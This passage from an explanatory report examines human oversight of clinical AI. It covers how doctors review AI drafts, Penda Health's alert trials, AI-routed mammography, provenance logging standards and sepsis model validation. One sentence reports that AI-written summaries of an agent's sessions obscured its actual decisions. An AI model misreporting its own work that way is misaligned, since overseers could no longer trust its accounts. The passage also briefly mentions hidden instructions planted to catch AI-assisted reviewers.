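| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

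The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists judge when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong answers far more often than those who saw the ranked list, but about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the bare diagnosis seems to come largely from the AI being right more often in that format, and from radiologists accepting more of its correct answers. When the researchers kept only the cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. A separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured it, so the question is open.

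The ranked list is the more worrying result, because doctors are used to thinking in lists of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options seem complete and discourage people from considering a sixth. Some of the effect may instead come from which cases the AI got wrong. The first answer on the list was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, compared with four for step-by-step reasoning, and radiologists might have made the same misdiagnoses unaided in the additional cases.

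Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step versions averaged 189 words, three times the length of the bare answers, so the explanations for 80 orders would come to about 15,000 words. And a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The doctor signing orders would gain more from something she could check in seconds, such as the latest nursing note displayed beside each order for a blood thinner.

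### An AI system that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, software called AI Consult checks clinicians' decisions for mistakes, instead of clinicians checking the AI's. The clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Whenever one of them finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends what the clinician has written so far to a language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

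- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. Penda learned much of the design by trial and error. An earlier version waited for clinicians to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The team then considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was embarrassed to change it. Staff would learn to ignore red alerts if there were too many, so missing vital signs trigger a red alert but many gaps in the patient's history do not.

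Two large evaluations have taken place at Penda. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the second.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, of which physicians rated 5,666 | 9,691 patients |
| Comparison | Clinicians at the same clinics, randomly assigned to work with or without alerts | The same |
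| Encouragement to use the alerts | Coaching, peer champions and individual scores | No added incentives or enforcement |
| Main measure | Errors that independent physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, no significant difference |

Both results can be true because most errors in a clinic's notes do not lead to treatment failure within two weeks. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the alerts and 49% with them, a reduction of about 72 per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of the errors avoided would have caused treatment to fail, the alerts would prevent about four failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000, with a plausible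 range from 13 fewer to one more, so it could not distinguish a benefit of this size from none.

(The adjusted estimate favours AI even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. Clinicians with and without AI saw patients at the 16 clinics in quite different proportions, and the adjustment allows for differences between clinics and clinicians.)

The trial also confirmed part of the earlier finding. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes higher with AI, with the odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high. They were still judging what clinicians wrote down, and some of the improvement may be in the writing, since the trial found no difference in whether patients with fever received appropriate antibiotics. That comparison included few patients, however. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the 2025 study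 and took part in its analysis. The physicians who rated the notes in that study agreed only moderately well on what counted as an error.

How clinicians respond to alerts matters as much as the quality of the alerts. During the 2025 rollout, the software showed red alerts to some clinicians and only recorded them for others. In the first month, before coaching began, clinicians who saw the alerts left them unresolved almost as often as those who did not see them. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then coached clinicians individually and told them how their rates compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts, compared with 40% among those who did not.

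The later trial added no such incentives. Its experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, in which people agree too quickly with a finished answer. People who have already made a decision may instead be too slow to change it when they meet an objection.

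Coaching can correct this, but a clinic that scores its staff on how often they clear red alerts also rewards them for deferring to the software. About 4% of the reviewed alerts gave advice that was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The software also misses errors. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the software's final treatment rating was green, compared with two-thirds where it was red.

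Running the model cost about four US cents per patient in the trial, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. The running cost excludes building the tool and coaching the staff. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI. This seems a good bargain for a clinic whose staff rarely have a senior colleague to ask, even if the benefit to patients is small, because when an alert is missed, the patient gets the decision the clinician would have made anyway.

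### More readers for riskier cases

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, whose detection results appear in the previous section, instead used a software-generated cancer risk score from 1 to 10 to set the number of readers. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

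*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. This means an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction that nearly matches the 44% reduction in workload the trial measured.

A single reader may miss cancers that a second radiologist would have found. The best test of this is the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports final results after two years of follow-up, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 with standard reading. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers eventually diagnosed, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Both methods correctly cleared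 98.5% of women without cancer.

The trial found that halving the readings for most women did not noticeably increase missed cancers. It was designed to show only that any increase in interval cancers was below 20%, and it did. Headlines reported a 12% fall, from 93 to 82, but the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a 35% fall and an 18% rise, so the trial does not establish that interval cancers fell.

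The benefit to women of the extra detections is less certain. Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, but only 0.2 fewer appeared between rounds, so most of the additional cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some are presumably dangerous tumours found early, and others may never have caused trouble. The cancers that appeared between rounds were less often large or aggressive in the AI group, which is encouraging, but these comparisons were descriptive and based on small numbers.

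MASAI tested routing and on-screen marks together, so it cannot separate their effects. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, used a design closer to independent judgement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the AI from swaying the radiologists, but it does not reduce their reading unless the AI also replaces one of them. When the AI replaced one radiologist, detection was no worse than with two, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. AI alone also met the trial's standard, which gives some idea of what MASAI could not measure.

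Some breast cancer screening programmes are adopting AI without waiting for more trials. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use it. England, however, launched a trial in November that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

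Routing is harder to apply to the 80 orders. A mammography score is based on the same image that the radiologist will read, but the ordering software had not read the one note that mattered, so it would have ranked the blood thinner as routine. A hospital could instead use a fixed rule that sends every order for a blood thinner after an operation to a slower queue. If eight of the 80 orders fell under such rules, the doctor could spend three minutes on each of them and 30 seconds on each of the other 72, and finish in an hour. Those 72 would get less attention, so the rules have to pick out the orders that most need it.

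### Test cases, workload limits and practice without AI

A hospital could plant test cases to measure how often its reviewers catch errors. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The hospital's software would add a draft prescription with a known error to a doctor's review queue, record whether she caught the error, and block the prescription from reaching the pharmacy if she did not.

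This remains a proposal. The experiments with planted errors took place outside live care. In live care, a planted error could harm a patient if it weren't blocked. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which is too wide a range to judge her by. A department that catches 120 of 200 can put its rate between 53% and 67%. Staff who know about planted errors may also review more carefully. That might be a reason to keep planting them, but it would make the measured rate higher than the rate in ordinary practice.

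There is even less direct evidence for limits on workload. A reviewer who has 45 seconds per order plausibly misses more than one who has three minutes, and Utah's draft law would not count a review that the clinician had no time to do properly. But no trial described here establishes a safe number of AI drafts per hour, and the number surely differs between blood tests and chemotherapy. A hospital that planted test cases could look for the pace at which reviewers start to miss more of them, and set the limit below that pace. Another way to reduce overload is to cut the number of readings, as in MASAI, but that helps reviewers only if managers do not fill the freed time with more images.

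Review also depends on the reviewer's skill, which using AI may erode. The best-known evidence is an observational study of 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. Detection of precancerous growths fell by about six percentage points after the introduction. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* notes that the total number of procedures also rose, so tiredness may explain part of the fall. The study can't show how much because it had no comparison group.

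Penda's clinicians, by contrast, seemed to improve. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the software's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed level among those who did not. They may have learned to avoid the mistakes, or only to write notes that did not trigger an alert. Since the alerts stayed on, the study does not show how these clinicians would perform without them. Agweyu and colleagues call for research into which designs build skill and which erode it. One difference may be that Penda's clinicians had to decide first and got feedback afterwards, whereas an endoscopist using AI has its help throughout the procedure.

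Doctors whose job is to catch a technology's errors need to keep the skills to do so for as long as that job exists. Some doctors doubt that every lost skill is worth saving, which is reasonable for skills that technology has made unnecessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at MetroHealth in Ohio, recalled that he used to worry about younger surgeons who trained on keyhole and robotic operations and could not open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because the newer techniques can handle many of the complications. Eric Poon of Duke Health described a more immediate problem in the same article: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

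Regular practice without AI is the usual suggestion for preserving physicians' skills, and *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards for this purpose. No trial described here shows how much practice is enough. A modest version would hide the AI's answer in a random one in ten cases until the doctor had recorded her own. She would keep in practice, and the hospital would learn how accurate she is without AI and whether that is changing. The other cases would take no longer than before.

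## Recording what the AI and each person contributed

When a reviewer misses an error, the hospital has to find out where the error came from before it can prevent the next one. In the sepsis example, nobody could have traced the error from the order form, because it had no field for the score or the nurse's call. A provenance record would have included the inputs, the system version, the output, the edits and the approvals.

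### A wrong dose in a discharge summary

Suppose a 76-year-old woman is treated in hospital for heart failure. On the morning she goes home, a doctor cuts her furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, from 80 mg a day to 40 mg because her kidney function is getting worse. An AI system drafts the discharge summary and a second doctor signs it. The signed summary lists 80 mg, and her family doctor prescribes that dose. Ten days later she is back in hospital with dehydration and kidney damage.

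A good record of the summary might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Input data as they stood | Medication list, version 12, retrieved at 10:04: furosemide 40 mg a day. Admission note: 80 mg a day |
| System version and settings | Versions of the model and the drafting software, the hospital's standing instructions to the model, the setting for randomness |
| Output | Draft of 10:05: "Continue furosemide 80 mg a day" |
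| What the reviewer saw, and for how long | The draft, open from 11:40 to 11:42. She did not open the medication list |
| Edits | A new date for the follow-up appointment |
| Reason for any override | None, because she kept the dose |
| Approval | The second doctor signed version 2 at 11:42 |
| Action | The hospital sent the summary to the family doctor at 11:43 |

The model had the right dose in the current list but used the old one from the admission note, and the doctor missed the mistake. An investigator can establish this by comparing the dose in the list, the draft and the signed summary.

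| Origin of the error | Retrieved medication list | AI draft | Signed summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 80 mg | 80 mg | 80 mg |
| Model | 40 mg | 80 mg | 80 mg |
| Editor | 40 mg | 40 mg | 80 mg |

The signed summary is identical in every row, so a hospital that keeps only the final version cannot tell the three cases apart, though each needs a different remedy. If the list was wrong, the hospital has to ask why it was out of date. If the model was wrong, the hospital or the supplier has to change the software. If the doctor typed 80 mg herself, the reason she gave may show whether she meant to.

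The recorded list has to be the one the software retrieved. If the first doctor had entered the new dose at 10:20, the software would have retrieved a list showing 80 mg, but the current list would show 40 mg. An investigator who opened the current list would blame the model for an error in its data. Software may also shorten or reformat a long chart before passing it to the model. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of automated research, therefore includes the exact input given to the model among the things to record, along with the model's confidence and the rule that turned its output into an action.

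### Storing enough to reconstruct the decision

Copying a whole chart for every draft would take a lot of storage, so a record can point to the data instead. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for clinical agents, combines pointers with a timestamp and a hash of the data the agent saw. A hash is a short code that can also tie an approval to an exact order. Here it shows if the data later changed, but it can't restore the old values, so the hospital also has to keep earlier versions of the chart.

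The record needs to include the draft itself, because running the model again may produce a different one. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in San Diego in which a language model answered the same questions about the same patients several times. The answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but 86.4% of the time when the model had to identify an infection from free-text notes. An investigator who reran the discharge software and got 40 mg would have learned little about the original draft, which listed 80 mg.

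The pilot used MedLog, a protocol that Noori and colleagues propose for recording every run of a medical AI model. A MedLog record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, internal artifacts such as retrieved documents, the outputs, the outcomes, and any user feedback. The software sends the first part of the record when a run starts, so a run that fails is still logged. Four pilots in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States produced more than three million records.

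The Swiss pilot used a model to estimate the risk of organ failure in intensive care. The pilot's records showed that the estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since a patient's last laboratory test rose from under two hours to over 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Doctors at the bedside could not see this problem, and could easily have mistaken the effect of old data for a patient's improvement. The score alone would not have explained the fall, so a useful record also lets an investigator work out how old each input was.

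Noori and colleagues point out that ordinary audit logs in hospital record systems do not capture the use of AI models. MedLog has no separate field for a reviewer's edits, reasons or approval, although its outcomes field can include the reviewer's later activity in the record system. To reconstruct the furosemide error, the hospital would have to link the audit logs and MedLog through a shared identifier.

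The time a reviewer spends reviewing is harder to establish than the time a window stays open. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* estimated active computer use using a cut-off of one minute without activity. Under such a rule, a doctor who reads for three minutes without touching the mouse may appear inactive, and one who takes a 50-second telephone call may appear to be working. The two minutes in the example are therefore fairly weak evidence of how carefully the doctor read.

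Reasons for an override are most useful if the reviewer writes them at the time. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that readers cannot distinguish an accurate later explanation from a rationalisation. American courts apply a similar rule to government agencies, which may elaborate on their original reasons but may not supply new ones. A few words such as "dose reduced for kidney function" would be enough for most overrides, and a short field is less likely than a long one to discourage reviewers from overriding.

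### Standards for describing who did what

Hospitals, suppliers and family doctors use different software, so they need a common format for these records. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format in *PROV-DM* (2013). It describes the history of anything in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the example, the medication list and the draft are entities, drafting and editing are activities, and the software and the doctor are agents. When one agent acts on behalf of another, the agent it acts for keeps some responsibility for the result.

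The W3C standard distinguishes between using something and deriving a result from it. If a doctor opens an AI draft, ignores it and writes her own summary, the summary does not derive from the draft. The log would show that she opened the draft before she wrote, but not whether it influenced her. People can use the standard to record such influence, but they have to determine whether it occurred.

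HL7, a health-data standards organisation, adapted this model for FHIR, its format for exchanging health records. *Resource Provenance* describes a record of how a document was created or changed. The furosemide case would need one such record for the drafting, with the software as agent and the medication list among the inputs, and another for the doctor's edit. References should identify exact versions where versions matter. Only the result and at least one agent are mandatory, so a valid record can omit the inputs and even the time.

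HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* covers a wider range of events, including someone reading a document. Systems create these entries as events happen and would generally not let anyone change or delete them. HL7 expects several systems to log the same event, because a mismatch between their entries can expose a problem. Separate logs matter for AI because, as Brandes notes from earlier research, a log written only by the audited party can't prove that nothing is missing. If the supplier's log contained two drafts of the woman's summary and the hospital's contained one, an investigator would know to look for the missing draft.

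HL7 is also developing labels for health data that AI has produced or altered. Its *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires any such item to carry a code meaning "Artificial Intelligence asserted". A fuller record of the model, its instructions, its inputs and the human verifier is optional. HL7 made the label mandatory after putting an earlier version to ballot. The current build is for trial use and is not yet an authorised publication.

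The label shows the family doctor that AI had some part in the summary, but not how large that part was or whether anyone reviewed the result. A summary in which AI filled in one field carries the same code as one that AI wrote in full. HL7 also leaves it to the software that produces the data to add the label. If a doctor pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot on her own phone, the hospital's software cannot detect that the label is needed.

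*AI Transparency on FHIR* includes a small example of the fuller record in its own history. For one list of codes, it names GitHub Copilot AI as author and John F. Moehrke as verifier. A reader learns who drafted the list and who took responsibility for checking it, but not what the check involved.

### What audit logs showed in New York

Hospitals can use ordinary audit logs to answer some questions about AI if their software records the right clicks. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used these logs to follow 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted a reply to each patient message. Staff could start from the draft, start from scratch or use their usual reply screen, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare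 settings*.

Staff used 19.4% of the AI-drafted patient portal messages. Use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, after the health system refined its instructions to the model. Drafts cut the time to handle a message by 6.76%, which NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports as about 20 seconds, although staff needed slightly more steps.

The logs also showed waste that a survey of users could have missed. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. The 19.4% is presumably a share of the answered messages, since otherwise nearly every reply would have started from a draft. If so, for every 1,000 messages, staff sent 200 replies, about 39 of which began with the AI's text, and the other 961 drafts went unused.

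These figures describe what staff did, which is an advantage over asking them. But a nurse who read the draft, borrowed its main point and typed her own reply would count as not having used it. The logs also can't show whether the replies were right because, unlike an experiment with planted errors, they don't include the correct answers.

Many researchers measure how much staff change a draft by its edit distance, roughly the number of characters someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn the draft into the final text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It reports that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them. However, edit distance is a poor guide to the judgement behind an edit, because correcting a dose from 80 mg to 40 mg changes one character, while rewording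 a greeting may change 50.

### Contributions that nobody can separate

A dose is easy to trace because it is a single value that passes from one document to the next. Suppose a doctor discusses a man's unexplained cough with a chatbot for 20 minutes. A question from the chatbot about pets reminds her that he keeps pigeons. She asks him when the cough is worst and suspects an allergic inflammation of the lungs. The chatbot's reply supports her suspicion and includes a draft referral, which she rewrites completely. A full log would show that the chatbot mentioned pets first, but not whether she would have missed the pigeons without it.

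*When No One Owns the Judgment*, a position paper for an October 2026 workshop, uses the term "contribution dissolution" for the difficulty of telling what a person and an AI each contributed to a piece of work. A person may write every sentence even though AI shaped the central idea, or AI may write most of the text from a plan the person already had. Readers cannot tell from the finished work which happened. Asking the person may not help either. The paper cites research suggesting that AI has little influence on people's overall direction but more on smaller decisions, which they do not always notice.

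The paper accepts that a record of the process can show where some of the influence came in, but its main objection is that even a perfect record would not show who understands the judgement and will answer for it. In its example, a scientist reviews a paper for a conference and submits criticisms that AI wrote. Whether this is acceptable may depend on whether she has assessed the criticisms and can defend them. The organisers of one machine learning conference used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who broke a ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Their method could detect AI use, but not whether a reviewer understood the criticisms she submitted.

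The paper therefore proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints" in addition to a description of the AI's role. At a checkpoint, a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for corrections. The institution chooses the few judgements that need a checkpoint and does not have to keep every prompt and revision.

The obvious place for a checkpoint in the discharge summary is at each change of medicine. Before signing, the second doctor would have to write the new dose and the reason for it in her own words. To explain the change in furosemide, she would first have had to find out about it, and then the 80 mg in the draft would have looked wrong to her. If the software filled in the reason, she could click through the checkpoint without checking the dose.

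No one has shown that such checkpoints work in medicine, and the paper's two cases come from scientific reviewing and journalism. The paper also seems too pessimistic about work that passes through clear stages, since the hospital can trace the furosemide error exactly. Logs suit doses, dates and test results. Checkpoints suit diagnoses and plans, because a log of how these were reached may run to thousands of words without showing whose idea they were. Having AI summarise such a log is risky. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries of an agent's sessions shortened or obscured its actual decisions.

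### Complete records that prove little

The second doctor's digital signature can prove that someone with her credentials approved version 2 and that nobody has altered it since, but not that she compared the dose with the medication list. Even if the log showed that she had opened the list, she might have been looking for something else.

Brandes tests how much software can establish by checking a record. In his account, a sufficient record is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. He took three invented records and made 164 variants, each with one defect. A standard format check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted the rest. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. A false record passed this check and the stricter ones he designed.

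Real records can have the same weakness. European Union law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform, and 18 had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the first round of coding, which Brandes then checked. Still, a hospital that audits its override reasons should have someone read a sample, because software would count "clinical judgement" as a completed field.

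### Why staff may hide what they did

People also leave things out of records on purpose. *When No One Owns the Judgment* draws on interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise and translate but seldom told colleagues, because colleagues might think them lazy or careless. Each journalist saw only the others' finished work, so the newsrooms never developed shared rules about which uses were acceptable. People may then discover undisclosed use only through its mistakes, such as the false citations in government reports described in a later section.

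If a hospital treats every disclosure of AI use as an admission of wrongdoing, its doctors would likewise have reason to use private chatbots, and its records would credit them with work the AI had done. The paper recommends that institutions define acceptable uses, let staff disclose them without automatically losing credit, and provide a way to correct mistakes. These protections need not excuse every use. Putting a patient's name into an unapproved chatbot is a breach of privacy whether or not the doctor admits it. The evidence comes from journalism, and doctors may behave differently, but they have at least as much to lose from looking careless.

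Record-keeping also changes behaviour. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues who altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The respondents came from many industries, so the figures are not an estimate for hospitals.

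Clinicians have some reason to be suspicious of logging. American hospitals developed audit logs to comply with privacy law, and *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity* describes how researchers now use them to study physicians' efficiency. The study of emergency physicians found a median of 1.3 hours of computer work after a shift. A doctor might welcome that figure as evidence of unpaid work, but a manager could use the same log to ask why she is slower than her colleagues. If she knows the hospital measures how long she keeps each draft open, she can leave one open while she does something else, and the measurement loses its value for investigators too.

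Keeping less detail would reduce the monitoring, and Noori and colleagues suggest keeping summaries long term and deleting detailed traces sooner. But a patient may discover an injury only after the hospital has deleted the trace that would explain it, so the retention period should allow for late complaints as well as any statutory logging duties (covered in the section on legal duties). Restricting access is probably the better protection. HL7 would typically limit access to raw audit entries to security, privacy and other system administration. A hospital could also give incident investigators access and show managers only department totals. It can't promise that the entries will stay inside the hospital, because lawyers already use audit trails in malpractice cases. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains that one use is to establish when a clinician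 first saw a note.

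## Monitoring deployed systems and switching them off

A hospital can use a provenance record to trace how a wrong dose reached one patient. By comparing hundreds of records, it can also find failures that a single reviewer would miss, such as an update that makes a model worse or drafts that serve one group of patients badly. Someone has to look for these patterns deliberately, because reviewers who work through one case at a time are slow to notice that a system is getting worse.

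### Knowing what is running and who owns it

A hospital can monitor only the systems it knows about, so it should keep an inventory of what each system does, which version is running, which patients it covers and who owns it. The owner has to be a named person with the power to stop the system, and a deputy needs the same power when the owner is away. A governance committee can approve systems and read monthly reports, but it meets too rarely to handle urgent faults.

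*Keeping an Eye on AI* gives authority over AI systems in radiology to a group that includes senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers, who can narrow a system's use, suspend it or require retraining. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody clearly holds such duties or carries them out, even though laws apply.

Inventories get harder to keep when staff can build their own tools. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a platform that searches and summarises patients' records. Clinicians ran 752 different tasks on it 15,322 times, and only two had completed central review for use across the whole organisation. The study recommends letting staff write tasks freely, logging everything and reviewing each task in proportion to its reach. Reach alone is a poor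 guide to what needs review, because a task that works out chemotherapy doses is risky even if only five doctors use it. The approach is sensible for lower-risk tasks, such as summarising old clinic letters. The study followed users for only 29 days after Scout opened to the whole system.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released a model that updates its estimate of each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

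*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, found that the model had an AUC of 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold without the tuning a hospital should do first. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also said that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The study's figures support this, although staff would have had to assess about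 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a study of 11,500 patients that linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. That link can't establish that the model saved anyone, but the study did measure deaths, which matter more to patients than the AUC.

Much of the dispute was about timing. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model tested this way gets credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor has already recognised. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after the clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined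 onset differently. Michigan's definition is more useful for a hospital that wants an early warning, because an alert that follows the antibiotic order comes too late.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, in a later test, the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests. This is consistent with the Duke doctor's complaint that ordering blood cultures seemed to trigger calls from Sepsis Watch.

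The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model performed worse in hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Epic made the fair point to TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the pooled studies mostly covered its first-generation models.

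Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, from Becker's. The Michigan validation had not yet been published, so the new version was not simply a response to it. Hospitals can train version 2 on their own patients, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found that it did better than the original at all four. In the table, the alert threshold at each site is set so that the model catches 60% of sepsis cases, and the last column is calculated from the published rates.

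| Health system | AUC | Threshold score needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | False alarms per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | about 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | about 110 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | about 60 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | about 40 |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. This is a practical reason to test a system locally before launch, ideally by running it silently for some weeks while staff work as usual. A local test can also show which patients the model leaves out. Version 2 gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and had no count. With those cases included, the threshold of 14 caught about 42% of Michigan's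 sepsis cases. No early warning could have done much for most of the patients without a count, but a hospital should know the 42% figure before it relies on the alerts.

Even this study may overstate the model's performance, because it counted a patient as septic only if a clinician had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which is reassuring. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

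As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. A hospital whose inventory records only "sepsis model" can't tell which version it is using.

### What a weekly audit can detect

A good result at launch may not last. Baydili and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can change without anyone modifying it, because the patients, equipment, coding or incoming data have changed. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking alert and override rates, false alarms, patient outcomes and calibration (whether, for example, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the condition). It also recommends breaking the results down by patient group, hospital and type of equipment. For software that writes drafts, the most direct measure is the error rate in a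 random sample that someone checks carefully against the chart.

Suppose a hospital checks 50 discharge summaries a week and investigates if it finds three or more errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of an investigation in any week is

1 − [(1 − *p*)^50 + 50*p*(1 − *p*)^49 + 1,225*p*²(1 − *p*)^48]

The three terms in the brackets are the chances of finding no errors, one error and two errors. With an error rate of 2%, which the hospital considers acceptable, the rule triggers in about 8% of weeks, or about four false alarms a year. With an error rate of 6%, it triggers in about 58% of weeks. Other rules give a different balance between false alarms and missed problems.

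| Summaries checked per week | Errors that trigger an investigation | Weeks triggered at a 2% error rate | Weeks triggered at a 6% error rate | Average wait at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 9% | 45% | 2.2 weeks |
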